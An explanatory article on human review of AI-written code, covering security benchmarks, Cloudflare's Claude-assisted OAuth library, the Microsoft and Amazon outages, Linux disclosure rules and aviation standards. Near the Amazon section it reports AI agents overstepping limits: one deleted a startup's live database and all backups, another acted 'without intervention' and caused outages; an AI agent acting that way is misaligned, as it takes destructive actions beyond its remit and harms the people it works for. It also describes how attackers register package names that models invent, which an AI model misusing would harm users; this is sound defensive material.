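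The drop is steeper when measured from lines of code. For agents that work alongside the developer, IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. The number of pull requests to review therefore grows much less than the amount of code, though each one may be longer.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, a measure of how easily more of one can replace the other. At zero, the scarcer of the two would completely determine the result. A simplified version with a single stage shows what 0.25 means. If *C* is the amount of AI-written code, *H* is the amount of human work on it and both have equal weight, the standard formula is:

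```
output = (0.5 × C^-3 + 0.5 × H^-3)^(-1/3)
```

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both *C* and *H* start at 1 and *C* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, output grows by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by no more than 26%. If human work also doubled, output would reach about 2.3 times its starting level. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the researchers' own model has several stages. But the example shows why more code adds little output when people's time is fixed.

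The human stages include testing and deciding what to build as well as review, so the study doesn't show how much of the missing output was held up in review, or how much of it reviewers were right to stop. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves.

### What reviewers say about the load

The survey Kerner describes is the *AI Code Review Report 2026* from LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Reviews had become slower since AI arrived, said 38%, while 25% said they had become faster.

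Most respondents (82%) said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This seems to contradict the evidence from the company with the target, but a manual review can be shallow. When asked how well they understand AI-generated code, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

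Deciding where to look closely is also difficult. Only 18% of survey respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system and how far a failure could spread, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A company could use a risk score like Meta's to direct their attention, but it needs records of past failures to build the score and check whether it works. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no measures of code review. Many companies would therefore struggle to tell whether the changes they now approve more quickly, or without a human reviewer, fail more often.

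## Security software

When a payment page crashes, customers complain, so a company that tracks defects will soon hear about it. A vulnerability in a login system can go unnoticed for years, because legitimate users can still log in and an attacker who logs in as a customer looks just like that customer.

### Why insecure code passes its tests

Suppose the online shop lets customers look up their orders, and an agent writes this:

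```python
def show_order(user, order_id):
    require_login(user)
    return orders.get(order_id)
```

The function checks that the visitor has logged in, then fetches the order without checking that it belongs to them. Anyone with an account can change the number in the web address and read a stranger's name, address and purchases. Customers reach the page by clicking on their own orders, so they always see the right one. A test that logs in a customer and opens that customer's order will also pass.

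To find this fault, a tester or reviewer has to think of something no honest customer would do. The security firm Hacktron writes in *hacking cloudflare vinext* that a programmer has to satisfy the requirements, while an attacker searches everything the requirements leave out, which is a far larger area.

Encryption is even harder to test, because badly encrypted data looks just as scrambled as well encrypted data, and the right key decrypts both. Many encryption schemes need a "nonce", a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. If a program always uses the same nonce, every message still arrives intact, but an eavesdropper who collects several messages may be able to work out what they contain.

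Mistakes like these are serious because most programs get their login and encryption code from shared libraries. One flaw in a library can expose every program that relies on it, and a fix protects only the programs whose owners install the new version.

### How often models write insecure code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), by researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks. The researchers turned each of 150 vulnerabilities in real software into three tasks: filling in one function, writing one file and building a whole project's source code. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

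Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked. The strongest agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks, compared with 16.4% to 24.7% for the others. These figures imply that at least about two-thirds of Fable 5's working solutions were insecure. The best agent succeeded in all three versions of the task for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

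These are not the rates to expect in everyday code, because every task comes from a place where a real project had a security flaw. The original code would have failed the security test on every task. The benchmark shows that the best agents often repeat known mistakes, but it can't show whether they make them more often than people do.

The instructions and the surrounding code also affect how secure an agent's code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) had agents add code to existing C and C++ projects, then checked that the project compiled and that a known attack failed. Every agent did worse when the existing code was insecure. A flaw that a reviewer misses may therefore make an agent's next change less secure. In a separate test, three agents wrote the server side of web applications from scratch, and all three did substantially better when given a general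 instruction to follow good security practice. The agents in the Singapore and Alibaba benchmark might also have done better with such an instruction.

Older or smaller models also did badly. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave 500 prompts to each of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average. The best model's rate was 48.4%. The rate was highest for integer arithmetic, at 87%. In a typical fault of this kind, a sum is too large for the memory set aside for it and can wrap round to a small or negative number.

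Measured rates of security flaws in AI-generated code depend heavily on how researchers look for them. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an evaluation of code from GitHub Copilot in which the static analysis tool CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who inspected the code by hand found it in 74%. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. Running real attacks gives stronger evidence. In BaxBench, a benchmark the same paper describes, attacks succeeded against about half of the web applications that had passed their functional tests.

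*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* compared human and AI functions using static analysis, so it may have missed many flaws in both. In Python and Java, the AI code had more security findings, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more of the serious memory errors. The researchers later ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 of their hardest tasks, and about a third of the results had security findings. Reviewers therefore have no good reason to assume that human-written C is safer or that a newer model has solved the problem.

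### Misusing encryption and login libraries

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the best-known figure on language models misusing security APIs, though that figure is now old. The researchers wrote 48 programming tasks for five Java security APIs, such as encrypting data, checking a server's certificate and signing users in through Google. They gave each task to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, 30 times. They checked some of the encryption code with a detection tool and all the other code by hand.

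About 70% of the programs misused the API, including every program on 23 of the tasks. On three other tasks, the model kept using APIs that their makers had recently deprecated, so the researchers left those tasks out of the misuse rate. One misuse was accepting a certificate for any server name, the same flaw as in the libcurl payment case.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so nobody should apply the 70% to current models. The kinds of mistake are still worth knowing. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), which uses some of the same tasks to test newer models, lists constant or predictable keys, keys that are too short and insecure modes of encryption. A reviewer who looks for a constant key will usually see it. An insecure mode can be invisible, as in this line of Java:

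```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

When Java code requests the AES cipher without naming a mode, Java's standard implementation uses ECB, which turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks. Although AES is a strong cipher, someone who sees the encrypted data can tell where the original data repeats.

People often misuse these libraries too. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) cites a study of 11,748 Android apps in which 88% misused at least one encryption function. This figure isn't comparable to ChatGPT's 70%, because an app may contain many encryption calls, while each of Mousavi's tasks covered a single security function. But it does suggest that models learned the misuse from code written by people.

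The Rust study found that models repeat people's mistakes and call functions that don't exist. The Rust compiler rejects a call to a missing function, but it accepts a key written into the code. General-purpose scanners are little help because they lack rules for encryption. Java has specialised tools such as CryptoGuard, but Rust had no widely used equivalent, so the researchers built their own detector. The programming language therefore partly determines how much a human reviewer has to catch without help from tools.

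### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes invent a whole package. For example, an agent working on the shop's exchange rates might add `shop-fx-rates` to the program's list of required packages. Programmers download packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where almost anyone can publish under an unused name. If nobody has published a package under this name, the installation fails and the agent will probably try something else.

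An attacker can exploit the mistake by asking models many similar questions, noting which package names they invent and registering one of them. The installation then succeeds, and the tests pass if the package fetches correct exchange rates, even if it also copies the shop's passwords to another computer.

A reviewer can catch an invented function by looking up its name, but this works less well for an invented package, because an attacker can publish a real package under that name. Reviewers should therefore investigate every new package in a change, checking who publishes it, how long it has existed and whether its source code is public. If the package is presented as serving a particular bank or project, the reviewer can also check whether that bank or project links to it. If ten lines of in-house code would do the same job, the reviewer can ask the author to drop the package.

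Even a careful review may come too late to stop a malicious package, because installing a package can run its code. An agent may have run that code on a developer's computer before anyone opened the pull request. A company can reduce this risk by letting agents install only packages that someone has approved, and by keeping passwords off the machines where agents work. Reviewers can then concentrate on requests to add packages to the approved list.

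### A login library written with Claude

In 2025 Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, published a login library called `workers-oauth-provider`. Cloudflare (2025) wrote in the library's introduction that Claude had helped to write most of it, and that "every line was thoroughly reviewed and cross-referenced with relevant RFCs" (the documents that define internet standards) by security experts who already knew those documents. Kenton Varda, the engineer who led the work, had initially expected Claude's code to be terrible.

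Cloudflare announced two security flaws within two months of creating the repository, even though experts were checking the code against a published standard. This looks like an easy case for human review.

The library implements OAuth, a standard that lets one program use a person's account on another service without learning the password. Suppose a customer wants an AI assistant to read their orders from the shop:

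1. The assistant sends the customer's browser to the shop's login server. The request includes the assistant's ID and a redirect URI, the web address to which the server should send the customer back.
2. The customer logs in and agrees to give the assistant access.
3. The server sends the browser to the redirect URI with a temporary code.
4. The assistant gives the server this code and receives a token, which lets it read the orders.

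The assistant's makers register its redirect URIs in advance, and the server must reject any other address in the first step. Otherwise an attacker can make a link with the assistant's ID but the attacker's address. If the customer has approved the assistant before, the shop may skip asking for approval in the second step. A customer who follows the link then sends the code to the attacker.

Cloudflare's library did not make this check. It checked the address only in the fourth step, according to the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025), which calls the missing check "much more important". By the fourth step, the attacker already has the code and can name a permitted address. The attack worked only against applications that automatically approve returning users, as many do. Cloudflare rated the severity at 6.0 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-4143 Detail*, an entry in the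 US government's vulnerability database.

The missing check, in which the server matches the redirect address against those registered in advance, is one of the oldest rules in OAuth. It appears in a 2011 draft, quoted in *Why are Fragments not Allowed in OAuth?* (2024), in the rules for a variant that sends the token directly.

The second flaw concerned PKCE, a safeguard against stolen codes. In the first step, the assistant generates a secret and sends the server a value derived from it. It reveals the secret only in the fourth step, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it. PKCE was optional in OAuth 2.0, but the draft of OAuth 2.1, which Cloudflare's library implements, requires it. The library contained the check, but an attacker could make it skip the check, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-4144 Detail*. Cloudflare rated this flaw at 5.3, while stack.watch's *CloudFlare Workers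 Oauth Provider* lists it as critical, at 9.8.

PKCE would not have stopped the attack through the redirect URI, because there the attacker starts the login and chooses the secret.

#### Did Claude write the faulty code?

The advisories don't identify who wrote the faulty code. Claude produced most of the library, so it may well have written the functions involved, but people also wrote some of the code. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, infinitebattery quotes a note from the project's history in which an engineer reports fixing one of Claude's bugs by hand after several prompts had failed. The redirect flaw is also hard to attribute because it is a missing check. If Claude left it out, the person supervising it did not notice.

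Varda knew about the rule. The advisory says he had thought about it a lot while designing the library, then "forgot to actually make sure the check was in the code", and nobody at Cloudflare noticed in time that it was missing. The developers of the payment kits, by contrast, apparently did not know what their libcurl setting meant.

A test could have caught the omission. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-4143*, the fix included a new test that sends an unregistered address and checks that the library refuses it. Anyone who had read the standard could have written that test before Claude wrote any code. When code implements a published standard, a reviewer can list every requirement and look for the code and the test for each. This is slower than reading the change from top to bottom, but it makes missing code much easier to see.

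#### What the experts caught and missed

Cloudflare's account of its review is hard to confirm. Neil Madden, an OAuth specialist, examined the library and found that one developer had put 21 changes directly into the shared code on the first day, with no sign of review (*A look at Cloudflare's AI-coded OAuth library*, shared on Hacker News by itsadok, 2025). Varda said in a Hacker News reply to srhtftw that most of the work took about five days. The experts may have read everything later, before the release, and the project's history would not necessarily show it.

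Madden also found that the code for generating random token IDs picked some characters more often than others. This made the tokens slightly easier to guess, though not enough to matter in practice. This classic mistake had apparently been there since Claude's first version. Madden took it as a sign that experts had not really checked every line, or had trusted Claude too much.

Expert knowledge clearly helped elsewhere. The library encrypts some user data so that only someone with a valid token can read it. Claude first derived the encryption key from a hash of the token (the output of a one-way scrambling function). But the library already used the same hash as the token's ID and stored it beside the encrypted data, so anyone who stole the database could have decrypted all of that data. The engineer noticed and told Claude to derive the key differently. Madden thought someone with less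 experience of encryption would probably have missed this flaw, and no ordinary test would have revealed it.

The repair mixes the token with a fixed value written into the code. Madden considered this fine because the value only has to make the second hash differ from the first and doesn't need to be secret. A reviewer who applies the usual rule against keys in code would wrongly flag it.

This case shows that a claim of line-by-line expert review is not enough reason to trust security code. One library can't show whether AI makes login code less secure, because nobody wrote the same library by hand for comparison and OAuth is difficult for people too. Madden, who used to work on a commercial OAuth product, recalls hundreds of security bugs in it despite expert review and a vast number of automated tests. The case also can't show how often expert reviewers miss flaws, because the only known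 flaws are those that somebody found and reported.

#### When breaking the standard is deliberate

Some of the library's departures from the standard are intentional. An application can use a refresh token to get new access without asking the user to log in again. OAuth 2.1 requires each refresh token to work only once, unless the server ties it to one application by encryption. Cloudflare's library also accepts the previous refresh token, so that users aren't locked out if an application loses the new one in a network failure.

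*Read the Issue Tracker Before You Read the Source*, a May 2026 audit by MarisollieNULL, found that someone who steals a refresh token can keep using it indefinitely. Madden had reported the problem in June 2025, but the library's maintainers had not replied by the time of the audit. The audit also found that the library still accepted a weak form of PKCE by default. Cloudflare had added a setting to disable this form but left the form enabled so that older applications would keep working. MarisollieNULL concluded that both behaviors were design choices that Cloudflare would not treat as bugs.

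A reviewer who compares the code with the standard will find both departures. To decide whether to accept them, the reviewer also needs to know why Cloudflare made them and what an attacker could access with a stolen token. A small shop might accept the risk to spare its customers some failed logins, but a bank probably should not.

The library leaves the page that asks users for consent to the application, so developers who use the library still have to secure that page. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers*, a guide to using the library to protect connections between AI assistants and other services, covers the consent page and sign-in through other companies. If an agent writes a consent page that automatically approves every returning user, the reviewer has to know that automatic approval made the redirect flaw exploitable, and check that the application runs a version of the library with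 the fix.

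## Infrastructure software

Infrastructure software includes cloud platforms, operating systems and the programs that control aircraft, trains and power stations. Many services can depend on the same system, so one fault can stop them all at once. Heavy traffic or a failure elsewhere may be enough to trigger such a fault, whereas Cloudflare's missing login check was harmless until an attacker looked for it.

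On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every departure in the country for more than four hours. According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), the FAA said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had hit its telecommunications network and made old equipment unstable. Investigators were still looking for the root cause days later.

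### Code that works until traffic rises

Suppose the online shop's program serves many visitors at once and asks the bank for an exchange rate whenever someone opens a page. Two tasks that change the stored rates at the same moment might corrupt them, so an agent adds a lock, which only one task can hold at a time:

```python
with rates_lock:
    rates[currency] = ask_bank(currency)
```

If the bank takes a tenth of a second to answer, each task holds the lock for that long, and the program can fetch at most ten rates a second. It copes with eight visitors a second. With twelve, the queue grows by two every second, and after a minute a new visitor has to wait about 12 seconds. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the task holding the lock is waiting for the bank. The repair is to ask the bank first and take the lock afterwards:

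```python
rate = ask_bank(currency)
with rates_lock:
    rates[currency] = rate
```

Both versions pass a test with one visitor. A reviewer has reason to prefer the second only if they know that `ask_bank` waits for another computer, which is part of that function's contract. Judging how much the difference matters also requires knowing how many visitors arrive at the busiest time, a number found in neither the code nor a library's manual.

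The reviewer also has to think about what callers do when something fails. Many programs repeat a request that gets no answer. If each caller tries three times, a struggling server may receive up to three times its normal traffic when it is least able to handle the load.

### Microsoft's November 2026 outage

On 12 November 2026, a fault of this general kind cut off many people's email for almost 24 hours. The fault was in Microsoft 365's network gateway, the servers that receive connections and pass them on to services such as Outlook. Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) reproduces a summary by Charles Lamanna, an executive vice-president at Microsoft, of the company's preliminary report.

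In July, Microsoft had begun installing a fix for an earlier problem on these servers. The fix contained a defect that, under certain loads, made tasks inside each server compete for the same lock until the server stopped responding. Microsoft installed the fix in stages over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months. Its load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and focused on weaker machines. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, where more tasks can run at once and compete for the lock.

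About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's chat service, Teams, moved from a separate gateway to this one, which added load and changed the traffic pattern. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service for an unrelated reason. When US traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to fail.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows how this spreads. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 100 requests a second and 8,000 arrive each second, so each server gets 80. With 14 servers out of service, the remaining 86 get 93 each, still within their limit. If another service then raises the total to 8,800, each gets 102 and starts to fall behind. When one fails, the system sends its share to the other 85, which get nearly 104 each, so the next failure comes sooner.

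In Microsoft's case, more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem stopped them from working. The outage also disrupted email and online crime reporting at some British police forces. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that it caused errors in the tools that connect OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI systems to Microsoft 365.

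The fault's age made recovery slower. Companies usually undo a bad change by restoring the previous version, but Microsoft's normal tools for this could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. Engineers had to build a new update. Each server then needed five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. A faulty configuration caused an earlier outage of Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and the company could start restoring the last configuration known to work on the same day, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*.

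A reviewer who knew about locks might have asked how long each task would hold the lock in the July fix. But to stop the fix, the reviewer would also have needed to know that newer machines make competition for the lock worse and that Teams might one day send its traffic through the same servers. A load test on the newest machines, with a neighbouring service's traffic added, had a better chance of exposing the defect. A reviewer who can't predict how code will behave under load can still ask what hardware the test used and which failures it simulated.

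Microsoft's planned fixes mostly limit how far a future fault can spread. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Windows Central) reports that the company will make failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to a failure.

Woodruff treats the outage as a baseline for code that people wrote and properly reviewed. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, but that does not establish how carefully anyone read the July fix. The outage shows that a serious fault can get through a large company's testing and staged rollout even when AI is not to blame. An outage at a company that uses AI is therefore weak evidence against AI-generated code unless someone traces the cause.

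Woodruff concedes that nobody can point to an outage that AI-written code caused, and offers broader figures instead. Faros AI analyzed data on about 22,000 developers and found that incidents in live systems per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. This increase is more worrying than the steady rates of reverts and bug reports in the company studies, but the teams in the Faros AI analysis may also have changed in other ways.

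### Amazon's outages and the disputed approval rule

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. During one of them, customers were unable for six hours to check out, open their accounts or see prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages.

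The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for that meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* quotes the briefing as listing, among the causes, new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

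Amazon published a rebuttal, and the two accounts differ on several points:

| Question | Press reports based on internal documents | Amazon's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a pattern of incidents over several months | One of that week's incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Is there a new approval rule? | Junior and mid-level engineers need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes | No |
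| What was the meeting? | A "deep dive" into the outages | A routine weekly review |

Some of the conflict over AI's role may come from the wording. Amazon's denial covers the incidents of one week, while the deleted reference concerned a pattern over several months. An "AI-assisted change" could also mean a change that a person made on an AI tool's advice. Amazon says that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company still says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let one engineer's error spread further than it should have.

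Accounts conflict on whether Amazon requires junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not. However, according to Roytburg, CNBC obtained internal documents in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Some extra scrutiny therefore seems likely, though its form is uncertain.

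If the reported rule did exist, its value would probably depend on whether the senior reviewer knew the system being changed. Years of programming did not predict who spotted the faulty calls in the API blindspot experiments, so a senior title is little assurance that a reviewer knows a particular library. Senior engineers may know which services depend on a component and what caused its last outage, but mainly for systems they have worked on. A senior engineer from another department might also have trusted the outdated wiki page, while a junior engineer who ran that system every day might have recognised the mistake.

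It would be better to require approval from someone who knows the component than to require senior approval for every AI-assisted change, which would send a small group a growing volume of changes, most of them probably harmless. The requirement could also depend on how much damage a change could do, regardless of who or what wrote it, as "controlled friction" for critical parts seems to do.

A rule about code changes also can't stop a mistake that never goes through code review. If the wiki incident involved no AI-written code, a reviewer looking for such code would have had nothing to check. AI agents can also act directly on live systems. Woodruff describes an agent that deleted a startup's live database and all its backups in nine seconds with a single API call in April 2026.

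Amazon had already disputed a report about an AI agent in February. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention", causing outages that were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said there had been only one event at its cloud business, AWS, and blamed misconfigured access controls, which can cause trouble with any developer tool. It still introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Unlike the reported approval rule, this safeguard covers actions as well as code.

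### A Linux patch that a model wrote

Most cloud servers run the Linux operating system, whose core, the kernel, divides memory and processor time among programs. Contributors send changes, called patches, to a public mailing list. The maintainer responsible for the relevant part of the kernel decides whether to accept them.

In June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a model had written an entire patch in Linux 6.15, including its description. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that Levin reviewed and tested the patch before submitting it under his own name. Steve Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted it, commented on the article that this was the first he had heard of the model's role.

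The patch replaced a hand-made table with one from the kernel's own library. This line had created the old table:

```c
static struct hlist_head event_hash[EVENT_HASHSIZE] __read_mostly;
```

The model's replacement calls the library instead:

```c
static DEFINE_HASHTABLE(event_hash, EVENT_HASH_BITS);
```

The library takes the table's size as an exponent of two, so the model correctly changed 128 to 7. But the new line leaves out `__read_mostly`, a hint to store the table beside other data that programs often read and rarely change. Processors keep copies of nearby data together, and a change to one item can force them to fetch the whole group again. The hint is meant to avoid some of those delays. A reader of the article pointed out that another version of the call, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, keeps the hint.

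The patch's mistake was removing the hint without saying so. Nobody in the discussion reported a measured slowdown. Rostedt said the table was not critical to performance and called the missing hint a "red herring", although he thought its removal should have been a separate patch. Another reader suggested that removing it might be an improvement, because current advice is to use the hint sparingly.

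Both people who checked the patch knew the code well. Levin wrote the library's table functions and said he had felt comfortable sending the patch because he knew them. He still missed the change, so even someone who knows a library's contract can miss a difference in a patch.

Rostedt said he had trusted Levin not to remove the hint lightly without mentioning it. A reviewer who knows that an author is careful can reasonably assume an unexplained change is deliberate, but that assumption fails when a model made the change and the author did not notice. Rostedt said that if he had known a model wrote the patch, he would have looked more closely and caught the omission. He may be right, but he said this after others had pointed out the omission, and the largest labelling experiment found no sign that knowing who or what wrote the code improves reviewers' decisions.

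### What the kernel now requires

Levin's talk started a long argument about disclosure. Some developers wanted a permanent label on each AI-assisted patch so they could later find every change a faulty tool had made. Jakub Kicinski replied that the information was "only relevant during the review" and that a label would be free advertising for the tool (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*). The kernel project chose a label, `Assisted-by`, and published its rules with version 7.0 in 2026.

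On 8 October 2026, about 30 leading developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the Linux kernel's AI-use label after only a few months, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*. About 10% of changes in the 7.3 development cycle so far carried the label (1,884 of 18,533). One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors use language models. If 90% of changes also had AI help, that would include roughly eight in nine of the unlabelled ones, and reviewers could learn almost nothing from a missing label.

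By early November, the Linux kernel documentation no longer included the section on the label. Under the remaining rules in its *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The person who submits the patch must add the line, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

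Before the label was removed, the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also asked contributors to name their tools, identify the parts those tools affected and explain how they tested the result. If a short set of prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include the prompts. They must be able to understand and defend everything they submit, and a maintainer may reject a patch without detailed review if the contributor can't.

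Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. Participants at the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of the permanent change log. Reviewers would then have the information during review, if the contributor is honest. But someone investigating a fault years later would have to search old emails for it. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect.

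Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, wanted to replace the label with another disclosure requirement, because a rule sets expectations even if some people break it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, rejected this. Whatever tools people use, he wrote, "I expect people to understand what they are doing". He thought the bigger problem was the growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools, and advised maintainers to give those patches low priority.

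Under the current rules, the submitter is supposed to know the code and check it first. A maintainer can test the submitter's knowledge by asking questions, but the submitter might pass them to the model and send back its answers. David Hildenbrand, another kernel developer, raised this worry in 2025. Levin's patch also shows that an honest, expert submitter can take full responsibility for a change and still miss part of it.

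### What aviation and industrial standards ask of a reviewer

A Linux maintainer decides how much evidence is enough, but a company that develops aircraft software has to show a certifying authority which checks it made. Under the 2011 standard DO-178C, developers break the system's requirements down into "low-level requirements", detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. Reviewers then check the source code against the points below. "Independent" means that someone other than the code's developer, or a suitable tool, has to do the check.

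| What the check must establish | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code meets its low-level requirements | Independent | Independent | Required |
| The code fits the planned software architecture | Independent | Required | Required |
| It is possible to verify the code | Required | Required | Not required |
| The code follows the project's coding standard | Required | Required | Required |
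| Each part of the code traces to a low-level requirement | Required | Required | Required |
| The code is accurate and consistent | Independent | Required | Required |

None of these checks is compulsory at the two lowest levels, D and E.

Tracing means recording which code implements which requirement. Suppose one requirement says that a program must switch to a backup sensor if the main one sends nothing for 50 milliseconds. The reviewer looks for the code that does this and can easily see if it is missing. Cloudflare's missing login check would have been just as easy to notice. Tracing from code back to requirements exposes code that no requirement covers, which is useful when a model adds features unprompted.

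The last check in the table, "Accurate and consistent", covers much of what an ordinary reviewer can't see in a code change. It includes how much memory the code uses, how long it takes in the worst case, how it handles errors and whether tasks compete for the same resource. Timing matters because a flight-control program fails if it calculates the right answer too late. This check is meant to find problems like Microsoft's gateway defect. A reviewer could establish the worst case only if someone had first specified the hardware and the heaviest load.

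IEC 61508 applies to equipment such as the shutdown controls of a power station, and the main standards for car and railway software build on it. Its part on software requires code to be readable, understandable and testable, and someone to review every module. The review can be a reading by one person, a walkthrough with colleagues or a formal inspection such as Fagan's. The standard recommends tracing between requirements, design and checks at its two lower safety levels and highly recommends it at the two higher ones.

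Its best-known rules on independence concern the functional safety assessment, a judgement of the whole system, separate from code review. An independent person may carry out this assessment at the lowest safety level, but an independent organisation must do it at the highest.

#### When a model writes the code

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are older than today's coding models, but both have rules for tools. Under DO-178C, if a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output as the standard demands, the company must "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that people can rely on it. A company can qualify a compiler-like program that generates code from diagrams because the program has a fixed specification. Qualifying a language model would be very difficult because it may give different code for the same prompt. The model does not need to be qualified if people verify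 all of its code in the normal way. IEC 61508 similarly adds requirements for tools that produce code.

An aircraft maker could therefore use a model to write code, but this would save only the time spent coding. People would still have to write the requirements, trace the code to them and carry out the reviews and tests.

Independence is less clear, because DO-178C does not say whether an engineer who prompts a model, reads the result closely and submits it is the code's developer. The cautious answer is yes, because the engineer chose what to ask for and accepted the code, so a second person should do the independent check. Otherwise a company could call the model the developer and the engineer the independent reviewer, and only one person would have read the code.

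Recent official guidance has mostly dealt with AI that runs as part of a system, rather than AI that writes the system's code. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, mainly for systems in which a trained model runs as part of the equipment or service. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document covers the computers that run factories, power grids and water systems, and advises against letting language models make safety decisions in them.

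An AI model that helps control a pump can behave unexpectedly while the pump is running, but one that only wrote the pump's program may have no role after that. The finished code does the same thing whoever wrote it, and the established duties to review, trace and test it still apply. A manufacturer can't meet those duties by citing guidance on AI.

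## Financial software

Microsoft restored email by repairing its servers, but repairing a payment program doesn't return money it has already sent to the wrong people. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but normally nobody can reverse one on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

Faults in financial software also repeat at machine speed. In August 2024, the operators of the Ronin Bridge, which moves digital assets between blockchains, installed an upgrade with incorrect settings. According to *CuEVM* (2026), a paper on running blockchain programs faster, someone exploited the mistake about 12 seconds later, in a transaction worth $34. A refined version of the attack took $10 million about 49 minutes after that, and the operators paused the bridge another 38 minutes later. The total loss was over $12 million.

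### Market conventions

A reviewer of financial code also has to know how a market counts. Suppose the online shop starts charging customers in their own currency, and an agent writes this:

```python
payments.charge(amount=round(price * 100), currency=currency)
```

Many payment APIs take the amount in the currency's smallest unit, so $30 is sent as 3,000 cents. Code that multiplies every price by 100 passes tests in dollars and euros but charges the wrong amount in some other currencies. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so the code charges a customer ¥300,000 for a ¥3,000 book. A Kuwaiti dinar has 1,000 fils, so the code charges customers in Kuwait a tenth of the price.

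In that example the payment library's manual would settle the matter. Sometimes the answer is in a legal agreement instead. Here are three standard ways to work out the interest on a loan of $1 million at 6% a year, from 1 January to 1 July:

| Convention | Fraction of a year | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Every month has 30 days and the year 360 | 180/360 | $30,000.00 |
| Actual days, in a year of 360 | 181/360 | $30,166.67 |
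| Actual days, in a year of 365 | 181/365 | $29,753.42 |

A model can program a loan calculation without a mistake even when it isn't the one the loan agreement specifies. A reviewer who hasn't seen the agreement can confirm that the arithmetic is right and still approve the wrong calculation.

### How Moonwell priced a $2,200 token at $1.12

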